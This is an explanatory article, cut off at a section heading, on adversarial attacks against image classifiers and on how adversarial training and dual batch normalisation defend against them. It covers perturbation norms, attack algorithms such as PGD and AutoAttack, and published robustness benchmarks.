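# Adversarial training and dual batch normalisation: why they help against known attacks and what they must know about the attack

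## What are adversarial attacks and batch normalisation, and what does it mean to know the attack type?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that reads a picture as a grid of numbers and assigns it to one class from a fixed list. An adversarial attack deliberately alters the picture so that the classifier picks the wrong class, often through changes too small for a person to see. Adversarial training is the best-established defence. Developers attack the network during training and train it to classify the altered pictures correctly. Dual batch normalisation (dual BN) adds to adversarial training by giving the network two sets of internal rescaling values, one for clean pictures and one for attacked pictures.

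Adversarial training and dual batch normalisation both help against attacks like those the developers used in training. It is less clear how similar the attacks have to be. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) concluded from tests on cancer slides that the two defences "require precise knowledge of the type of attack used in the inference". Inference is the stage at which a trained network classifies new images. "Type of attack" can mean several things, and the conclusion is much more plausible under some of these meanings than others.

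### Adversarial examples and perturbation sets

Adversarial attacks are older than modern neural networks. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards institute NIST (2025) lists work from 2004 on fooling the simple linear classifiers in spam filters. Around 2013, two research groups independently found an efficient way to fool neural networks.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) defines the term formally for an image x that the classifier correctly puts in class y. A second image x̂ is an adversarial example for x if the classifier's highest-scoring class for x̂ is not y, the distance between x̂ and x is at most ε, and every value in x̂ lies between 0 and 1, so that x̂ is a valid image.

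The second condition needs a measure of distance, called a norm. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. A picture with three grey pixels shows how these norms differ.

| Change to the three pixels | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
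| (0.03, −0.04, 0) | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| (0.04, 0.04, 0.04) | 0.04 | 0.069 | 0.12 |
| (0.07, 0, 0) | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

If the ℓ∞ norm may not exceed 0.04, the attacker may make the first two changes but not the third. Under an ℓ1 limit of 0.07, the first and third changes are allowed but the second is not, so neither rule is simply stricter than the other.

The set of changes that a rule permits is the perturbation set, and the maximum size ε is its radius. Papers also call this set the "threat model" or, when a norm and a radius define it, a "ball" around the image. The larger the image, the more a change's size can differ between norms. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small colour photographs, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in all. The usual radius for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, about 3% of the range from black to white, which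 is the most common setting in the results that Bai, Luo and colleagues (2021) collected in *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*. Shifting all 3,072 numbers by that amount produces a change with an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. Turning a single number from 0 to 1 produces a change with an ℓ2 norm of only 1, but its ℓ∞ norm is almost 32 times the limit.

Perturbation sets can also be defined without norms. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) also treat small rotations and shifts of the picture as a set of allowed changes. They call a set of allowed changes a "perturbation type", and "attack type" has the same meaning from here on.

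*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows why a shift of 3% can matter. A linear unit multiplies each of its n input values by a weight and adds up the products. If an attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. With ε = 8/255, m = 0.1 and n = 3,072, the sum rises by about 9.6. Each change is small, but they all raise the sum. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so an attacker has to look for the right direction.

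### Attack algorithms, and what the attacker can see

An attack algorithm searches a perturbation set for a change that causes an error. Its options depend on how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, as NIST defines it, the attacker knows everything about the system, including any defence. An attack designed around a particular defence is called an adaptive attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and typically can only send in images and read the output. The output may be a score for every class or only the predicted class, which is harder for the attacker. Attackers can also build a substitute model, attack that, and hope the altered images fool the original too.

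White-box access gives the attacker the gradient, which shows for each pixel value how a tiny change would affect the loss, the error score that training tries to lower. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, uses the gradient once. It moves every value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x̂ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated smaller steps and projects the result back into the perturbation set after each one. For example, if a pixel starts at 0.50 and the ℓ∞ radius is 0.04, a step that moves the pixel to 0.55 is projected back to 0.54. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard attack for both training and testing.

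Square Attack needs no gradient. It recolours a randomly placed square of the image, checks the class scores, and keeps the new colours only if the correct class's score has fallen relative to the highest score among the other classes. The squares shrink as the search goes on.

AutoAttack combines four algorithms so that one can succeed where another fails. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built it from two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a third white-box attack called FAB, and Square Attack.

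All of these algorithms can search the same perturbation set, and a single algorithm can be adapted to search different sets. Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote ℓ∞ and ℓ2 versions of Square Attack that use the same loop but differently shaped updates. However, an algorithm may not work equally well on every set. Tramèr and Boneh found PGD inefficient for ℓ1 changes and had to design a separate attack for them.

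Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on unaltered images, and robust accuracy is the share on images altered by a stated attack. If an attack algorithm finds no harmful change, there may be none in the allowed set, or the algorithm may have missed it. Croce and Hein show the second case with a published CIFAR-10 model that was so confident in its answers that the gradient came out as zero for almost every pixel, which left PGD with no direction to follow. They divided all the model's raw class scores by a constant, which cannot change which class wins. The model therefore made the same decisions and was exactly as vulnerable, but PGD worked far better and the measured robust accuracy dropped. Across more than 50 models from 35 papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but two cases, and the gap exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models. A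 robust accuracy is therefore best read as an upper estimate, and a figure from PGD alone is best treated with some suspicion.

### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation has nothing to do with attacks in origin. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced it to make training faster, and on one image classifier it reached the same accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps. A neural network processes an image in layers, and in the networks at issue here each layer produces many channels, a channel being the output of one learned filter across the picture. Batch normalisation takes each value x in a channel and computes

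y = γ · (x − μ) / σ + β

Here μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, known as its normalisation statistics. Subtracting μ and dividing by σ gives the channel a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scale γ and shift β are the affine parameters, which the network learns along with its other weights. They let the network give the channel a different mean and standard deviation where that helps. Setting γ = σ and β = μ would undo the normalisation.

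Networks train on small groups of images called batches. Suppose a batch of four images gives one channel the values 3, 9, 11 and 17. (A real channel has a value for every position in every image, and the calculation pools them all.) The mean is 10. The deviations are −7, −1, 1 and 7, their squares average 25, so σ is 5. The normalised values are −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4. If the network has learned γ = 2 and β = 1, the channel passes on −1.8, 0.6, 1.4 and 3.8.

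The third image's 11 became 1.4 because of the other values in its batch. In a batch with 17, 19 and 25, the mean would be 18, so the same 11 would be well below the mean and the output would be −1.8. Many networks set negative values to zero at the next step, so they would turn this −1.8 into zero and lose the signal.

That is tolerable in training, but a finished classifier's label for a patient's slide should not depend on which other slides arrived with it. At inference the network therefore uses stored values for μ and σ, which software usually collects as running averages during training. *Source code for torch.nn.modules.batchnorm*, from the deep-learning library PyTorch, has a default rule that keeps nine tenths of the old average and adds one tenth of the new batch's value. If the stored mean was 8 before the first batch above, it becomes 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 10 = 8.2. PyTorch updates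 the stored variance (σ squared) in the same way, except that for storage it divides the batch's sum of squared deviations by three instead of four, a standard correction for small samples, which gives 33.3 instead of 25. A stored variance of 16 becomes about 17.7, and its square root is 4.21. If training stopped there, an 11 in this channel would always become 2 × (11 − 8.2) / 4.21 + 1, or about 2.33, whatever else was in the batch.

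So the stored numbers are a fixed part of the finished network, and they summarise its training images. Dual BN stores two sets, one from clean images and one from attacked images. Suppose the attacked set has μ = 12, σ = 5, γ = 1.5 and β = 0.5. The same 11 then comes out as 0.2 instead of 2.33. The network's filters are identical in both cases, but such differences occur in every channel of every normalised layer, and together they can change the answer. The network's clean branch uses the clean set, and its robust branch uses the attacked set.

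### Three things a defender might have to know

With these terms the 2022 conclusion divides into three questions.

Developers must choose a perturbation set before adversarial training starts, because the algorithm that makes the training attacks searches that set for them. Most defences use a single set, and Tramèr and Boneh point out that they typically offer no guarantee outside it. On this reading, knowing the attack type means having correctly guessed in advance whether the attacker will spread small changes over the whole image, concentrate large ones on a few pixels, or rotate it.

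Strictly, the radius is part of the perturbation set, but a defender can get the norm right and the radius wrong. Robust accuracy falls as the radius grows, and it falls at different rates for different models, so a claim that a model is robust means little without both the norm and the radius. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of radius changes model rankings. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, scores each model with AutoAttack at a single fixed radius. When Scionis and colleagues varied the radius, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places under the ℓ2 norm, and all ten of the models they tested on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, moved by at least two under ℓ∞.

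The third question is which branch should run when an image arrives. The first two call for a forecast, made once, about attackers in general, but this one needs an answer for every image, without the defender being told whether anyone has tampered with it. Xie and Yuille brought separate normalisation into the study of robustness in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019). They acknowledged that whether an image has been tampered with is unknown at inference, and simply reported results for each branch separately. *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that only one branch can run at a time and that the clean branch has almost no robustness. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) describes the best published results of such methods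 as depending on an "oracle" that always picks the right branch, which no deployed system has.

Plain adversarial training produces one network with one set of stored values, so every image takes the same path at inference, whether or not it has been attacked. The third question therefore applies only to dual BN. If "used in the inference" refers to choosing a branch, the 2022 conclusion cannot hold for both defences in the same sense.

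On a fourth reading, the defender must know the attacker's algorithm. The 2022 study by Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues can be read this way because it lists six "types of attacks", five of which are FGSM, PGD, FAB, Square and AutoAttack, all run at the same radii. In principle, this reading demands the least knowledge from the defender. Mądry and colleagues aimed to protect a network against every change in the perturbation set, and such a network would resist any algorithm confined to that set, including ones not yet invented. Training only approximates this goal because it relies on one imperfect search algorithm to find the worst changes. Researchers therefore still need to test whether a network trained on PGD also withstands Square Attack at the same norm and radius, but this test measures how well the training worked. The defender does not need to know in advance which algorithm the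 attacker will pick.

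## How does adversarial training make a network resist the attacks it was trained on?

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss L small on average over the training images x and their labels y. Adversarial training replaces each image's loss with the highest loss that any change δ in the perturbation set S could cause. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max objective, where E stands for the average over images:

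min_θ E [ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is training. Mądry and colleagues trace problems of this form to the statistician Abraham Wald, who worked on them in the 1930s and 1940s.

Finding the exact inner maximum is out of reach for large networks, so adversarial training settles for the worst change that PGD can find.

### One training step

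The usual settings for CIFAR-10 are an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and ten PGD steps of 2/255 each. With this radius, the attack can change a pixel value of 100, on the scale from 0 to 255, to any value from 92 to 108. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained with these settings in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, while Mądry and colleagues originally took seven steps of the same size.

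1. PGD picks a random starting point in the allowed range, say 105.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. If a higher value here would raise the loss, the value goes up by 2, to 107. Otherwise it goes down by 2.
3. Another step upwards would give 109, which is outside the range, so PGD projects the value back to 108.
4. After ten steps PGD stops. The training program computes the loss on the altered image, using the original label, and adjusts the weights to lower it.

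All 3,072 values move at the same time, each in its own direction. Ten steps of 2 add up to 20, and the allowed range is 16 wide, so a value can reach any part of the range from any starting point. When the same image comes up again, the weights have changed and PGD starts from a new random point, so the network trains on a different attack.

Step 4 needs justification because it treats δ as fixed, although adjusting the weights also changes which δ is worst. Mądry and colleagues justify it with Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation. At a maximum, a slight shift in δ has no first-order effect on the loss, so the gradient computed with δ held fixed is the right one for the weights. Strictly, the theorem does not apply, because the networks are not smooth functions and PGD only approximates the maximum, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in their experiments.

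They also checked how good the approximation was by starting PGD from 100,000 random points for each of several test images. For each image, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. A much worse change could still exist in the set, but gradient methods are unlikely to find it.

The training worked well on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. At a radius of 0.3, FGSM cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. After adversarial training, the network scored 95.6% under FGSM and 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack tested. CIFAR-10 was harder, and the trained network scored 87.3% on clean images but 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20-step PGD, both at a radius of 8/255.

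### What the choice of norm does to the weights

A single linear unit shows what this training changes inside a network. Suppose the unit's score is w·x, the sum of each input value times its weight, and a positive score means the answer is correct. A change δ to the input shifts the score by w·δ, so the attacker picks the allowed δ that makes w·δ as negative as possible.

Under an ℓ∞ limit, the best attack is the one Goodfellow and colleagues described, which moves every value by ε in a direction set by the sign of its weight. Here each move lowers the score, and the total drop is ε‖w‖₁, the radius times the sum of the absolute weights.

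Under an ℓ2 limit, a larger change to one value leaves less room to change the others. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·δ cannot fall below −‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂. The attacker reaches that bound by pointing δ directly against the weights, δ = −εw/‖w‖₂, which lowers the unit's weighted sum by ε‖w‖₂. Under an ℓ1 limit, the best attack changes only the value whose weight is largest in absolute value, which lowers the sum by ε times that absolute value. The norm that measures the damage is the dual of the norm that limits the attacker.

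Suppose two units have weights (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, −2, 2, −2), and both give an image with the values (0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 0.2) a score of 0.8. With a radius of 0.15 in each norm, the lowest scores an attacker can force are as follows.

| Attacker's limit | Weights (4, 0, 0, 0) | Weights (2, −2, 2, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| ℓ2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| ℓ1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

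The ℓ∞ attacker fools only the second unit, which spreads its weight over all four values. The two units are equally robust to an ℓ2 attack, and the second is more robust to an ℓ1 attack.

Adversarial training subtracts the largest drop the attack can cause from the score before computing the loss. A common loss for a score s is log(1 + e^(−s)). With an ℓ∞ limit, s becomes w·x − ε‖w‖₁, so the loss is low when w·x is high and the sum of absolute weights is small. The ℓ1 norm pulls every non-zero weight towards zero equally hard, which tends to eliminate small weights that contribute little. With an ℓ2 limit, the penalty is ε‖w‖₂, which pulls on each weight in proportion to its size and so mainly shrinks the large ones.

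### Flattening the loss around each image

A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image its loss is roughly a straight slope. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, then

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ

Applying the linear unit's calculation to g gives a worst loss of about L(x) + ε‖g‖₁ under an ℓ∞ limit and L(x) + ε‖g‖₂ under an ℓ2 limit. Adversarial training lowers this sum, so it has to make the network classify the image correctly and make the loss flat around the image.

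For any other perturbation set, the extra term is the largest value of g·δ that the set allows. Slopes in directions the set excludes add nothing to it. If the attacker could alter only the top half of each picture, the term would not push training to flatten the loss for changes to the bottom half. This is one reason why resistance to one perturbation set may not carry over to another.

Under the same approximation, the distance to the nearest error is roughly the score's margin divided by the dual norm of its slope. In the example above, the first unit's ℓ∞ distance is 0.8/4 = 0.2 and the second's is 0.8/8 = 0.1, so an attack with radius 0.15 defeats only the second. Scionis and colleagues use such an estimate as the starting radius for one of their attacks, which then searches for the smallest change that causes an error.

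Developers can also flatten the loss without generating attacks, by penalising its gradient directly. But Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, describe adversarial training as the most effective defence in practice, though one without formal guarantees. A likely reason is that the straight-line approximation of the loss gets worse as the radius grows. PGD recomputes the gradient at every step, so it can follow the curve of the loss, while a gradient penalty, like FGSM, uses only the slope at the starting point.

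A network trained with FGSM can fail completely against a different attack at the same radius. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports results for one-step training on CIFAR-10 at several ℓ∞ radii, with each network tested against AutoAttack at its training radius. Plain FGSM training gave a robust accuracy of 74.72% at 2/255 and 61.58% at 4/255. At 8/255 robust accuracy fell to 0.00%, although clean accuracy was still 84.89%, a collapse known as catastrophic overfitting. Mądry and colleagues had seen a similar failure and attributed it to the very narrow range of examples that one-step attacks produce, which the network can learn to handle without becoming robust to anything else. At small radii the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find similar changes.

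### The cost in computation

Multi-step attacks take a lot of computation. Each PGD step needs a forward pass through the network and a backward pass to the image, and a ten-step attack repeats this ten times before each weight update. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as a normal one. An attack step takes somewhat less than a normal iteration because it does not need gradients for the weights. Large training sets increase the total further. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 images, but the group's best model trained on 300 million different synthetic ones and used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

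One-step training has become a more serious alternative. The better variants in the 2025 comparison avoided collapse at 8/255 and reached 35.77% to 42.43% accuracy under AutoAttack. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% at the same radius on ResNet-18, a fairly small network. About half of the training runs collapsed without the paper's new safeguard, and none of four collapsed with it. The only method in the paper's comparison that scored higher used multi-step attacks and took several times as much computation. The two papers used different networks, so the gap between 42% and 50% does not cleanly measure progress.

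### The cost in clean accuracy

The CIFAR-10 network that scored 87.3% on clean images after adversarial training can reach 95.2% with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss of accuracy across the 186 models on four RobustBench leaderboards, comparing nearly all of them with ordinary classifiers of the same or a similar architecture. The robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, and by 8.5 points on ImageNet at 4/255. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the gap was 17.5 points. About half of the comparisons use a related architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With only exact matches, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 14.0 points, but the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet gaps hardly change.

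Researchers disagree about why adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. Mądry and colleagues point to the size of the network. An ordinary classifier has to separate points, while a robust one has to separate the whole box of allowed changes around each point, which can require a much more complicated boundary. When they trained small networks against PGD, some assigned every image to the same class, even though the same networks could learn the task from clean images. Wider networks did better. On this view, the loss of accuracy should shrink as networks grow, and to some extent it has. The best model of Bartoldson and colleagues, which is far larger and trained on far more data, reaches 93.68% on clean CIFAR-10 images, still well short of the 99.5% that Bunzel lists for the best ordinary classifier.

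A more pessimistic explanation is that robustness and accuracy conflict in principle, which is how Bunzel summarises a 2019 analysis by Tsipras and colleagues. The linear unit shows how such a conflict could arise with pictures in which each of the 3,072 values averages 0.51 in one class and 0.49 in the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.25. A single value identifies the class only about 52% of the time, but a unit that adds them all up is right about 99% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker with a radius of 8/255 can shift every value by 0.031, which is more than the 0.02 difference between the class averages, and make almost every answer wrong. Adversarial training would drive all of the unit's weights to zero. The network would then lose information that was useful on clean images, and extra capacity would not bring it back.

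Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) proved in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* that an adversarially trained, simplified transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches, can have close to zero error on both clean and attacked inputs. Their bound on the clean error has the form e^(−A), where A grows with the strength of the signal relative to the noise. For attacked inputs, A is multiplied by (1 − τ/‖μ‖)², where τ is the attacker's radius and ‖μ‖ is the size of the signal. If the radius is half the size of the signal, the exponent is a quarter as large, and the error is still tiny if A is large.

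The two arguments are compatible because they assume different data. In the transformer analysis, one patch carries a signal larger than any allowed change and the other patches are pure noise, so the network has no weak clues to lose. On real photographs, the accuracy that must be lost depends on how much of the useful information is in features that an attacker can erase within the radius, which neither proof establishes.

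A third possibility is that some attacked training images no longer match their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues found preliminary signs that training attacks can produce such images. If an attack makes a picture of a horse look like something else, the network is still trained to call it a horse, and learning from that wrong label could plausibly hurt its clean accuracy too.

### TRADES: separating accuracy from stability

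Whatever the cause, developers want to control the trade-off. The min-max objective gives them little control beyond the choice of radius, because it trains only on attacked images. TRADES, a widely used alternative from 2019, has a separate term for each goal. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, state its objective for a single image as

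L(y, f(x)) + λ · max_{δ ∈ S} KL( f(x), f(x + δ) )

Here f(x) is the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the classes. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much the attack changes the network's output probabilities. Because the loss includes clean images, TRADES is a form of mixed training.

A robust error occurs when the network misclassifies the clean image, or when it classifies the clean image correctly but the attack changes its answer. The original CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was wrong on 54.2% of images under 20-step PGD. About 12.7 points of that were errors on clean images, and the other 41.5 were correct answers that the attack changed.

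Suppose there are two classes and λ is 5, the value that Bartoldson and colleagues used (they call it β). The network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 after the attack. The clean loss is −ln 0.9, or 0.11, and the KL divergence is 0.23, so the total is 0.11 + 5 × 0.23, or about 1.24. Now take an image for which the correct class gets 0.3 both before and after the attack. The KL term is zero, so the total is the clean loss of 1.20. The two totals are nearly the same, but almost all of the first comes from instability, and all of the second comes from misclassifying the clean image. Raising λ makes training concentrate on instability, but usually lowers clean accuracy. Training still needs the clean loss, because a network that gave every image the same probabilities would have a KL term of zero but couldn't classify anything.

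TRADES also changes the attack used in training. PGD now maximises the KL divergence between the network's outputs on the clean and altered images, which does not require the correct label. At the clean image the divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is also zero and PGD has to start from a slightly altered image. Wei and colleagues show that for a small change δ the divergence is approximately ½ δᵀFδ, where the matrix F describes how sensitive the class probabilities are to each change in the image. TRADES flattens these probabilities in the directions that S allows, much as the min-max objective flattens the loss.

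### How robust the best networks are

Bunzel lists the most robust model on each of the four RobustBench leaderboards as of mid-2026. Robust accuracy in every row is accuracy under AutoAttack at the stated radius.

| Dataset | Norm and radius | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
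| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The ImageNet radius is half the CIFAR radius, so the rows do not show that ImageNet is easier than CIFAR-100. The newest models in Bunzel's data are from 2024, which suggests that the leaderboards have changed little since then.

All four records come from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which modified the best existing adversarially trained networks rather than training new ones. It added a filter before each activation function, the non-linear step that follows a layer. The filter uses each channel's mean and standard deviation over the training set. If a value lies within a set number of standard deviations of the mean, the filter replaces it with the mean, which erases small changes an attacker has made there. This raised robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.56% to 62.12% on ImageNet, with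 almost no change in clean accuracy.

These gains may overstate the network's robustness. The filter's output is constant near the mean, so no gradient passes through it there, which could make the network harder to attack with gradients without making it much more robust. Square Attack is the only part of AutoAttack that works without gradients. RobustBench invites adaptive attacks to complement AutoAttack, particularly when a score appears too high.

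More computation alone will probably not bring CIFAR-10 close to 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off at a robust accuracy of about 90% at the 8/255 radius. People seem to have a similar limit. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network had got wrong. Assuming they would have classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%. The panel was small and not neutral, but much of the result is explained by the images themselves. The team judged that 727 of the 2,629 no longer showed a recognisable example of the labelled class, and some clearly showed a different one. Without those images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. Part of the remaining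 gap on CIFAR-10 therefore exists because the perturbation set at 8/255 includes some changes that alter what the picture shows.

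## Why give clean and attacked images separate normalisation?

Training only on attacked images costs clean accuracy, and the obvious remedy is to put clean images back into the training data. The simplest mixed loss is a weighted average of two terms:

α · L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · L(θ, x + δ, y)

α is the weight on the clean image's loss. With α = 0 this is the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues, and with α = 1 it is ordinary training. A common choice is 0.5. Unlike TRADES, this loss directly penalises wrong answers on the attacked image.

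Training on a mix of clean and attacked images predates PGD training. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied it to ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, using batches of 32 images, 16 of them attacked. They recommended batch normalisation and found it important for every batch to contain both kinds of image. Their network lost less than one percentage point of clean accuracy and scored about 74% under a one-step attack, but only 1.5% under an iterative attack with a radius of 16/255. The training attacks had only one step, which could explain this failure even if normalisation played no part.

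### Mixed training with one shared set

Xie and Yuille repeated the experiment with much stronger training attacks. They trained ResNet-152, a 152-layer network, on ImageNet with 30 PGD steps and a radius of 16/255. Each attack aimed at one randomly chosen wrong class. This is harder than causing any error, so the accuracies are higher than they would be under an untargeted attack and can't be compared with RobustBench scores.

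With ordinary training, this network classifies 78.9% of clean images correctly. In the other runs, Xie and Yuille used all the attacked images and varied the share of their clean originals they added.

| Clean images added | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, 10 PGD steps | Accuracy, 2,000 PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| 20% | 68.0% | 54.6% | 32.1% |
| 40% | 73.9% | 54.1% | 29.1% |
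| 60% | 75.5% | 54.6% | 15.3% |
| 80% | 77.4% | 56.8% | 20.3% |
| 100% | 78.0% | 56.2% | 20.9% |

A ten-step attack is too short to reveal the drawback of mixed training. The fully mixed network recovers almost all the lost clean accuracy and is slightly more robust to that attack than the network trained without clean images. Under a 2,000-step attack, however, its accuracy is 20.9%, which is 18.3 points lower than the other network's. Its accuracy was also still falling, from 26.6% at 500 steps, while the other network's had levelled off at about 39%.

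The collapse was worse when the training attacks were weaker. When training used five PGD steps instead of 30, the fully mixed network scored 0.0% against the 2,000-step attack, while the network trained only on attacked images scored 35.9%.

### Two distributions in one batch

Xie and Yuille blamed batch normalisation. They hypothesised that clean and attacked images come from two different distributions, or "domains", and that a single mean and standard deviation describe the mixture badly.

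Suppose that in one channel the clean images produce values with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 3, and the attacked images produce values with a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 5. In a batch with equal numbers of both, the mean is 10. The variance is the average of the two variances, 17, plus 4 for the distance between the means, so the standard deviation is √21, or about 4.58. After normalisation, the clean values have a mean of −0.44 and a standard deviation of 0.65, and the attacked values have a mean of 0.44 and a standard deviation of 1.09. Neither group has the mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1 that normalisation is supposed to produce. The affine parameters cannot correct this, because the same γ and β apply to both groups.

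With a second set of values, each group gets its own mean and standard deviation, and both come out at 0 and 1.

### One training step with two sets

Xie and Yuille took their two-set design from AdvProp, a training method that Xie, Tan and colleagues introduced for a different purpose in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019).

1. The training program draws a batch of clean images.
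2. PGD attacks these images on the robust branch, so every gradient it uses passes through the attacked set of normalisation values.
3. The network processes the clean batch with the clean set, which gives the clean loss.
4. The network processes the attacked batch with the attacked set, which gives the attacked loss.
5. The program adds the two losses and adjusts the weights to lower the total.

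The two branches share every layer except normalisation, including the convolutional filters, so both losses change the shared weights. Each branch has its own γ and β, which change only in response to that branch's loss. The stored means and standard deviations also stay separate, because each batch contains only one kind of image. Kurakin and colleagues had advised mixing clean and attacked images in each batch.

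Step 2 uses the attacked set because the two branches compute different functions, so a change that fools one may not fool the other. The clean branch has almost no robustness. If PGD attacked that branch, it would quickly find changes that fool it, but many of them would probably be too easy for the robust branch to learn much from.

### What the second set changed

With separate normalisation and fully mixed training, ResNet-152's robust branch scored 38.3% against the 2,000-step attack, up from 20.9% with shared normalisation and close to the 39.2% from training on attacked images alone. Its clean branch scored 79.3% on clean images, slightly better than ordinary training, so the same filters could work for both clean and attacked images.

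However, no single branch did both. The robust branch's clean accuracy was 64.4%, only two points higher than when training included no clean images. Dual BN recovers the lost clean accuracy only if clean images go through the clean branch.

Xie and Yuille also tested the effect of retraining only the normalisation layers, leaving the filters unchanged. They retrained these layers on clean images for a few epochs (passes through the training data) in the network trained only on attacked images, and its clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to 73%. When they retrained an ordinary network's normalisation layers on attacked images, it scored 0% against the 2,000-step attack. Retraining the normalisation layers can therefore adapt robust filters to clean images, but it cannot make ordinary filters robust.

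Two further observations seemed to support the two-distribution hypothesis. In 20 randomly chosen channels of the dual BN network, the stored statistics differed clearly between clean and attacked images, with attacked images tending to have larger means and variances. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) shows a similar difference between two networks, one trained on clean images and the other on attacked ones. This is weaker evidence because separately trained networks also have different filters.

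The other observation came from group normalisation, which computes its statistics within each image, so it never mixes clean and attacked images. A fully mixed network that used group normalisation and a single set of parameters scored 39.0% against the 2,000-step attack and 67.5% on clean images. But *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) reports that robustness fell to almost zero without separate layers for the two kinds of image, whatever the type of normalisation. If that holds generally, mixed batch statistics cannot be the whole explanation.

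Xie and Yuille noted exceptions to the collapse, since one shared set was enough on ImageNet at radius 8/255, and earlier studies had found the same on small datasets such as CIFAR-10. Xie and Yuille suggested that the two distributions are closer together in these cases. For CIFAR-10, at least, the exception seems to depend on the test. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with the mixed loss at 8/255 and compared one set with two.

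| Normalisation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, 10-step PGD | Accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set | 88.06% | 49.75% | 7.03% |
| Two sets, robust branch | 82.77% | 51.33% | 46.19% |
| Two sets, clean branch | 94.91% | 0.32% | 0.10% |

The second set adds 39 points of robustness under AutoAttack but less than two under ten-step PGD, so testing with ten-step PGD alone would miss most of the benefit. As on ImageNet, mixed training with one set produced a network that resisted a short PGD attack but was not robust.

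### AdvProp: attacked images as extra training data

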